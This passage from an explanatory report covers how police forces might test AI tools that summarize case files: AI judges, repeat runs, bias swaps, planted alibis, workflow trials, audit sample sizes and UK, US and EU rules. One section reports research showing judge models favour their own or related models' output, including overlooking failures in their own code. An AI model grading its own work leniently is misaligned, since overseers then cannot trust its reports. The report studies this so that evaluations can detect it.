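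The judge kept 98% of its recall when it saw only the most relevant 11% of the source. This is encouraging for long case files, provided that the search finds the right passages. But it applies only to checking what the summary contains, because a checker can't find omissions by reading only passages selected to match the summary.

### Do automatic judges agree with experts?

Models that check claims sometimes agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but this can be misleading when people mark most claims as supported. In the data center test, GPT-4o matched the human marks 90.0% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.1%, while a second person matched them 88.6% of the time. A program that marked every claim as supported would have matched 90.5% of the human marks without finding any errors.

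The choice of judge also changed the result. GPT-4o marked 1.6% of the tool's claims in the main test as unsupported, while GPT-6 Astra marked 9.4%. A supplier could report either number for the same tool. For police work, a strict judge is probably safer because a person can dismiss a false alarm, but nobody is likely to recheck a claim that was marked as supported.

Evidence from other fields is mixed:

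- *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with ordinary human markers on 522 cases, using an expert auditor's marks as the answer key. The judge did better on almost every measure.
- *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between several open models and a legal expert. The test covered only 30 documents, and the models often disagreed with each other.
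- *InsightPro* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas matched experts' scores about as closely as the experts' scores matched each other. Weaker models did worse.

Customer-support notes are short, and the quality of a research idea has little to do with faithfulness, so none of these results can replace a test on police files. But they suggest that a new judge should be better than the older ones used in most published tests.

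Software still has trouble finding the key facts in long files. When Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the full court documents and asked for the 26 checklist items, it scored 46.9 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 72.2 on the easier task of finding them in an expert's summary. A model that read the documents in chunks found far more of the facts, but its early mistakes stayed on the list as it read on. Newer models may do better, but for now a person should at least check the list of key facts.

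### When a model marks its own work

A model may rate text too favorably if it or a related model wrote it. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open models and found that judges gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judge's choice in 55.4% of comparisons, which is another reason to mark claims one at a time instead of asking which summary is better.

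Grading each claim separately doesn't remove a model's bias toward its own writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas. When a text failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written the text. In a coding test, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, but it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models.

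A model that checks its own summary may miss errors more because it repeats the misreading that caused them than because it favors its own writing. For example, a model that confuses two brothers in a case file could confuse them again when checking the summary, and so mark the error as supported.

Hiding which model wrote the text removed only about 8% of the bias in medical tests for *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced the bias without eliminating it. The bias isn't universal. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

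The safest approach is to use a judge model from a different family than the one that wrote the summary, and to test it on some summaries with known errors. If it misses an inserted "not", its other verdicts deserve little trust. People should also check a random sample of the claims it passed, since checking only the claims it flagged would never reveal the errors it missed.

### Run the same file again

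An officer normally sees only one summary, but the tool can produce a different one each time it runs. A tester can have it summarize the same file 20 times and count how often each key fact appears. Average recall doesn't show this, since 80% could mean that the same 20% of facts are always missing or that different ones are missing each time. If an alibi appears in 14 of the 20 summaries, an officer who sees only one has about a 30% chance of missing it.

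A few runs may not reveal that a tool sometimes omits a fact. If it omits the fact in one run out of ten, the chance that five runs will all include it is 0.9^5, or about 59%. With 20 runs, the chance falls to about 12%.

A model's "temperature" controls how randomly it chooses words, and some suppliers let users set it to zero. This makes the output more stable, but *M-GATE* (2026) notes that the output still isn't strictly deterministic and that some reasoning models don't allow this setting. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traced some of the remaining variation to small changes in the probabilities the model calculates for words, which mattered most for words with a probability between 20% and 80%. In a police summary, a close choice between "threatened" and "warned" could fall in that range.

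Different wording isn't necessarily a fault, so *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) measures changes in meaning separately from changes in faithfulness. A tool could also be consistent but inaccurate, for example by leaving out the alibi all 20 times.

### Change the name or the sex

A tester can check for bias by making two copies of a record that differ only in a person's name or sex, then comparing the summaries. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) did this with real records about 617 older people in London. Summaries by Google's Gemma emphasized men's physical and mental health more and played down women's needs more often. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Both were small models from 2024, but because their results differed, a force has to test the model it plans to use.

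To make the pairs fair, Rickman discarded those whose sentences no longer matched in length, and excluded records that wouldn't describe a comparable situation after the gender was swapped, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy. Rickman also rejected one tool for measuring the tone of the summaries because it gave different scores to records that were identical except for gender.

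The excluded domestic violence records are among those where police would most want to detect bias. A force could test for it by keeping the person's sex the same and changing only the name, to one associated with a different ethnic group. This is worth trying because *Whose Story Gets Told* (2026) found that models summarising life interviews tended to emphasise work for Black women and leisure for white women.

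Any edit can change a summary, so a test that swaps names needs controls. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), which studied search software, compared swaps between ethnic groups with swaps within a group, with invented names and with changes to unrelated words. If changing Emily to Anne alters a summary as much as changing Emily to Lakisha, the difference probably isn't due to race. The tester should also compare the difference with the variation between repeat runs.

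Opposite results can cancel out when averaged. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on invented emergency calls, with and without a description of the suspect as a Black man. Three of the five scenarios showed no overall effect. The description slightly raised the models' response to a drunk man outside a bar, but lowered it when a caller reported being followed home. The test may partly have measured the effect of adding any description, because only one version of each call described the suspect's race.

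A simpler test is to leave a person's sex out of the record and check whether the summary adds it. Calder and colleagues warn that a model may choose "he" or "she" based on someone's job. If the summary calls an unnamed nurse "she", the model has added a detail that no witness gave.

### Hide a fact that helps the suspect

Suppose a tester takes a 300-page burglary file and adds a bus driver's statement that puts the suspect on the other side of town at the time of the burglary. The statement goes on page 10 in one copy, page 150 in another and page 290 in a third, and the tool summarizes each copy 20 times. If the alibi appears in 19, 12 and 18 of the summaries, the tool's recall is 95%, 60% and 90%. The overall figure of 82% doesn't show that the tool omitted the alibi most often when it was in the middle of the file.

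The tester should also plant an equally important fact that incriminates the suspect. If the tool reports that fact from page 150 in 19 runs but the alibi from the same page in only 12, position alone can't explain why the alibi is left out, and the tool may be biased towards the prosecution.

In the civil rights test, the leading models did worst on related cases, settlements and the monitoring of court orders. These facts were rare and usually came near the end of the documents, so we can't tell from the results whether the models missed them because they were unusual or because they came late. Moving the same alibi to different places in the file separates the two explanations, because only its position changes.

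The tester should repeat the exercise with a slanted instruction, such as "summarize the evidence that he did it". When Pačes-Wiles and colleagues told a model to argue as a corporate executive, it covered 85.2% of the points it should have addressed, down from 100% without a role, because it left out evidence against its side. Adding an opposing role raised coverage to between 96% and 100%. A police force could try the same remedy by asking for the case against the suspect and the case for him, then checking whether the bus driver appears.

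## Testing the whole workflow before operational use

A police force has to test a summarization tool together with the people who use it, because the number of people wrongly charged depends on detectives, sergeants and prosecutors as well as on the software. Even if the tool summarizes burglary files almost perfectly in tests, a detective can give it a slanted instruction, and a sergeant can approve the draft without opening the file.

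A test that uses only neutral prompts would miss problems caused by the instructions officers give. In *R v Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, a police officer had given Microsoft's Copilot a victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", to get the highest sentence (Dolan and Hill, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, 2026). The statement drew on what the victim had said, so it might have scored well for faithfulness. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that, in the similar Derbyshire case, a detective allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions, and that several rape convictions are under review.

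The tool with the better score can also be the worse choice. Suppose Tool A writes smooth prose with a serious error in 2% of summaries, and reviewers catch 30% of those errors. Tool B writes short points with times from the video. It makes a serious error in 3% of summaries, but reviewers catch 80% because each point is easy to check. Out of 1,000 summaries, the number of faulty ones that reach the next reader is

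Tool A: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 14, and Tool B: 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 6.

These catch rates are invented. But at Ogbonna and colleagues' workshop, people testing video summaries strongly preferred time-stamped points to polished prose, partly because readers infer a story from prose.

### Closed cases first

Testing on closed cases can't harm anyone's current case. Once experts have scored the claims and links, the force can test how the summaries affect people's decisions. It could give different prosecutors different versions of the same cases: an AI summary reviewed by an officer, a summary written by an officer, or the full file. The force should assign the versions at random, show no prosecutor the same case twice, and hide who wrote the summaries.

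Prosecutors who read the same full file may disagree, so the trial needs a second group with the full file to show how often that happens. The results might look like this:

| What the prosecutors read | Charging decisions that differ from the first full-file group's |
|---|---|
| Full file (second group) | 8% |
| Officer's summary | 12% |
| Reviewed AI summary | 13% |

In this invented example, ordinary disagreement could explain most of the 13%. The AI summary looks almost as good as the officer's, but the direction of the differences also matters. If errors from the officers' summaries were split about evenly between wrong charges and wrongly dropped cases, while errors from the AI summaries were nearly all extra charges, the AI summaries could do more harm.

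A small trial can't rule out that the AI summaries are a few percentage points worse. If the two kinds of summary were equally good, the force would need about 520 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out, with 95% confidence, that the AI summaries were 5 percentage points worse. Ruling out a 3-point difference would take about 1,450 in each group.

The College of Policing's *Validation and verification*, guidance for forces in England and Wales, suggests a comparison that takes less work. A force gives the same interview transcripts to the tool and to someone who routinely writes statements, then asks an expert which versions they prefer. This is a useful first check, but the expert may prefer a fluent statement that contains an invented detail, such as a street light. The force would learn more by asking the expert to make a charging decision from each version and comparing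 those decisions with the one made from the full file.

Testers could show investigators a link chart, ask whom they would look into first, and compare their answers with those of colleagues who had only the records. When intelligence agencies test with old cases, the model's training data may include the outcome of a well-known crisis, which would make the model's assessment look more perceptive than it was. Testers should therefore use events that happened after the training data ends or that never became public.

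Testers can also safely plant errors in summaries of closed cases to see whether reviewers catch them. The Federation of American Scientists describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which experienced officers tried to correct reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text, and they knew this was a university exercise, so a trained force might do better.

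A force needs to plant many errors to measure how often its reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 70 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 61% to 79%. If only 25 of the 100 are omissions and reviewers catch ten of those, the interval for omissions is about 21% to 59%, which is too wide to be much use.

### A shadow run

A closed file is easier to summarize than a live one, because nobody is still adding statements or waiting for laboratory results. In a shadow run, the tool summarizes live cases, but the officers and prosecutors on them work as usual and never see its output. A separate team reviews the AI drafts under normal time pressure, and evaluators later compare the reviewed drafts with the summaries produced in the usual way.

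The College of Policing tells forces to lock a tool before any real-world test, so that it can't change halfway through, and to make sure the test's outputs don't affect the public. The second rule needs an exception. Suppose the AI summary mentions an alibi that the investigating officer missed. Keeping quiet would protect the experiment but might send an innocent person to prison. The evaluator should read the original statement, tell the prosecutor, and record that the trial influenced the case. The same should apply if the tool turns up a threat to somebody's life.

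### Limited live use

After a successful shadow run, a few officers can start using the reviewed summaries in real cases. Ogbonna and colleagues propose starting with crimes such as shoplifting and moving on to more sensitive ones, such as sexual offences. The Federation of American Scientists similarly suggests starting with traffic incidents rather than felony arrests, and with a small group of officers who are comfortable with the technology.

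This limits the harm, but it also makes the tool look better than it is. A shoplifting file may contain one video and one statement, while a rape file may contain thousands of messages. Officers who like the technology may also write better prompts than their colleagues. Good results from enthusiastic officers on shoplifting cases are a reason to try the next stage, but they can't replace testing at that stage.

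During live use, someone who didn't work on the case should pick finished summaries at random and compare them with the source records. Police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a monthly audit that compared AI-generated reports with video. The sample has to be random because officers can report only the errors they notice. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error, an audit of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and an audit of 150 has about a 95% chance.

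The force should also keep planting errors. Ogbonna and colleagues warn that officers may be saving time only because they accept the output uncritically. If review time falls from ten minutes to two and reviewers still catch as many planted errors, the saving is probably real.

The people in these cases should know about the test. Asking for consent is difficult when a victim is distressed, and a victim who agrees can later withdraw. Ogbonna and colleagues therefore suggest that forces and their lawyers consider other legal grounds for using the data, while still telling people that AI is involved.

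### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose a reviewed summary has a probability *p* of containing a serious error. The chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
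|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

A supplier that demonstrates 30 flawless summaries has shown very little about its tool's error rate. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test cases if none contains an error, and about 4,740 if one does. The force should set the number of test cases in advance, because testers who can stop whenever the results look good will sometimes pass a bad tool by luck.

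A good tool can also fail this trial. If its true error rate were 1 in 2,000, half the permitted maximum, it would have only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 74%. A force that wants to give good tools a fair chance of passing needs a larger trial that allows a few errors.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that the markers find every serious error. Summarizing 150 files 20 times each doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases. If the markers find only 80% of serious errors, the force needs 3,750 clean cases instead of 3,000 to support the same limit. The limit also applies only to the overall mix of cases. If 150 of the 3,000 cases involved an interpreter, the limit for those cases alone is 1 in 50.

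Few forces could run a trial this large alone, but ten forces could run it together with 300 cases each if they used the same version of the tool and the same definition of a serious error. The Society of Evidence Based Policing's *Beyond Responsible AI* criticises police pilots for using different methods and outcomes, and for reporting findings in ways that don't transfer easily. If the ten pilots were incompatible, their results couldn't be pooled, and 300 cases without a serious error in each pilot would only support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on that pilot's serious error rate.

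### Beyond reasonable doubt?

In June 2026, Wright's *Police in England and Wales told to halt AI use* in the Financial Times reported an intervention by Police.AI, the new national centre for AI in policing. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, several forces had started using commercial tools for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed them. VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements* adds that forces were using AI to prepare disclosure documents.

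Alex Murray, who runs Police.AI, said he had intervened "in some cases", according to IBTimes UK, though some of the coverage makes this sound like a national ban. It is unclear whether he could have forced a chief constable to stop. Under the Home Office's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), Police.AI tests tools and gives advice, while chief officers decide whether to use them.

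Murray said that technology in the criminal justice system must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". The phrase sets the right tone, but forces can't use it as a pass mark because it describes how sure a jury must be about one defendant, and courts don't give it a number. If a force took it to mean that 99% of summaries must have no serious error, 10 in every 1,000 could still have one. The College of Policing, by contrast, tells forces testing generative AI that they are "not looking for perfection" and should usually compare the tool with a person doing the same job.

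A sensible acceptance rule would combine the two approaches: serious errors should be no more common in reviewed AI summaries than in officers' own, and their rate should also be below a fixed ceiling. The ceiling matters because existing work can be poor, as the inspectors of police files found. The ceiling could be 1 in 100 for a note handing a shoplifting case to a colleague, and 1 in 1,000 for a summary that could support a guilty plea, though these numbers are a matter of judgement. Ogbonna and colleagues want forces to define success before they buy a tool, but they don't propose a pass mark or a sample size.

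Police.AI is starting to run larger tests. In a June speech, *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, policing minister Sarah Jones promised that up to ten forces would pilot tools that triage, disclose and summarize digital evidence. The pilots and technical assessments are due to run this financial year, before a wider rollout in 2027. Jones also argued that Police.AI should check the underlying models once for everybody, since most products rely on the same few.

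A national test would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but the College of Policing still requires every force to test machine-learning tools on its own data. A national test can't show how carefully tired officers at a given station read the drafts.

Police.AI also has a reason to want the tools to pass. The Home Office expects it to save 6 million police hours a year by 2028 (*AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*). The campaign group Liberty objects to police forces "marking their own homework". Ogbonna and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise: outside organizations set up the tests, and police supply the sensitive data.

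### What an update does to the result

A run of 3,000 clean cases tests one model with one set of instructions and one search system. If the supplier replaces the model, the limit of 1 in 1,000 no longer applies. The old result is still some evidence that the product works, but nobody can say how much without testing the new version.

A force can test an update by running the new version on a set of marked files while the old version stays in service. This is better than refusing every update, because suppliers withdraw old models and the new one may well make fewer mistakes. If officers review the new drafts in the usual way and 300 files contain no serious error, the new upper limit on the serious error rate is 1 in 100. That is ten times the old limit, so officers might go back to writing the most sensitive summaries themselves until the new version has passed on more cases.

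The force should replace some of the test files each time, because a supplier that has seen them can tune its product to them. It should also retest when it changes the workflow, even if the model stays the same. For example, if a manager halves the time allowed for review, the old catch rate no longer applies.

### When to stop

Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that a force seriously consider taking a tool offline when the tool and workflow no longer work as they should. It is easier to do that if everyone has agreed on the triggers beforehand. Abandoning a tool after a single serious error would be too strict, because a tool that makes one in every 1,000 cases would be expected to make three in 3,000. Carrying on as if nothing had happened would be worse. A force could use rules like these:

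| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One serious error contributes to an arrest, charge or plea | Pause the tool for that type of case, find the cause and look for other affected cases |
| An audit of 1,000 cases finds four serious errors, when the ceiling is 1 in 1,000 | Stop using the tool everywhere |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors than the agreed minimum | Officers write the summaries until review improves |
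| The supplier changes the model without notice, or the software loses drafts | Stop until the force has repeated the tests or fixed the records |

A trigger of four or more errors in an audit of 1,000 cases rarely stops an acceptable tool and usually stops a bad one. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the audit would find that many errors only about 2% of the time, compared with about 73% if the rate were 5 in 1,000.

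After a halt, the force has to find the earlier summaries that might contain the same fault and tell the prosecutors and defence lawyers in those cases. Officers also have to be able to do the work themselves, and a chief constable will be very reluctant to turn the software off if staff can no longer write a case summary. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that officers periodically complete tasks without the tool to keep their skills.

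### American proposals and federal rules

The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, to test every new AI report-writing product and every major update. The institute would share the results with all of the roughly 18,000 US law enforcement agencies. A federal agency already tests facial recognition products similarly.

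One overall score per product wouldn't be enough, because the Carnegie Mellon researchers found that error rates differed between products and between types of report. In one assault case, the AI report stated that the victim had refused to go to a medical facility, when the source information showed only that the victim was not taken to one. The Federation also proposes that local departments audit finished reports and plant errors, to measure the part of the workflow that a national test can't.

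*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), sets binding rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A system stays in this category even if a human oversees the decision. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists certain law enforcement activities among the examples of high-impact AI.

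Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, have someone uninvolved in its development review the impact assessment, and monitor the system in use. They must also plan how to reassess it after a significant modification, and must stop using it if it doesn't comply.

These rules have large gaps. They don't apply to local police. An agency could argue that the investigator's judgement, not the AI summary, was the principal basis for an arrest. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable, so a trial on real suspects could go ahead without all the usual testing. The chief AI officer can also waive requirements. OMB defines a significant modification partly as one that makes earlier evaluations misleading, but an agency may not be able to tell whether a change does this until it has tested the new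 version.

The memo doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, and its rules for high-impact AI exempt the intelligence agencies. It might therefore require testing for a federal drug investigator's summarizing tool but not for the same tool at the CIA. The CIA still has to follow ODNI's directive on AI, which requires periodic audits.

### Which summarizing tools EU law reaches

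The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Its list of high-risk police uses includes evaluating the reliability of evidence and profiling people during an investigation, but doesn't mention summaries. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and their accompanying examples give some idea of which systems count as high-risk.

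| What the tool does | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Helps police judge a witness's credibility by checking whether their statements are consistent | High-risk |
| Analyses movements and past offences to pick out possible suspects when a child is missing | High-risk |
| Sorts convictions and probation reports into a case file for a risk assessment | Exempt as preparatory work |
| Tags financial documents before someone evaluates them as evidence | Exempt as procedural or preparatory work |

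A tool that only condenses a witness statement would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, but adding that the witness seemed unreliable would probably bring it under them. A link chart that ranked people by how likely they were to be involved in a crime would probably count as profiling, which rules out an exemption. A chart that only showed who had phoned whom is harder to classify.

Suppliers can't avoid the rules just by requiring a human to approve the output. They also can't avoid them by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would assess the combined system. But the draft may leave a summarizing tool unregulated because of the tool's stated purpose, even though a plain summary that leaves out an alibi can do as much damage as a bad credibility score.

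SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines won't be binding even when final and have no formal timetable for adoption. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk police systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Arthur Cox sets out. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security.

### Is this too slow?

Delay has drawbacks. The Home Office cites an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases that prosecutors then decided not to pursue. Waiting can also lead to more errors. Suppose 5% of officers' summaries contain a serious error, compared with 1% of reviewed AI summaries. If a force writes 10,000 summaries a year, delaying the tool by a year would result in 400 more summaries with serious errors.

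Testing need not take long, though. If marking a case takes three hours, 3,000 cases take 9,000 hours, which is 0.15% of the 6 million hours that Police.AI hopes to save each year. Twenty people working full time could finish in about 13 weeks. Officers on live cases can work as usual during the first two stages. Very large files are harder to test, since the average fraud case contains over 4 million documents and nobody could check a summary against all of them. Testers would have to plant facts in those files and see which ones the tool finds.

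Human summaries have also largely never had to pass such a test. Researchers have studied other parts of police work, but the results were often bad. In *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, Milne (2026) cites a 1992 study of more than 600 police interviews in England and Wales, which found that officers routinely looked for confirmation of what they already assumed. A national evaluation in 2001 still found significant deficits. The research helped to build better interviewing methods, and nobody concluded from it that officers should stop interviewing people.

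For a fair comparison, officers' summaries should go through the same trial. If they do worse than the reviewed AI summaries, keeping the tool out of use will be hard to justify. There is still good reason to demand more evidence about the software before a national rollout, because a fault in a widely used model could affect every force at once, while one officer's bad habit affects only that officer's cases.

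The amount of testing should therefore depend on what the summary is for. A few hundred test cases without an error might be enough to let officers use a tool for shoplifting handovers, where a colleague will soon open the file anyway, but a tool whose summaries may persuade someone to plead guilty needs thousands.
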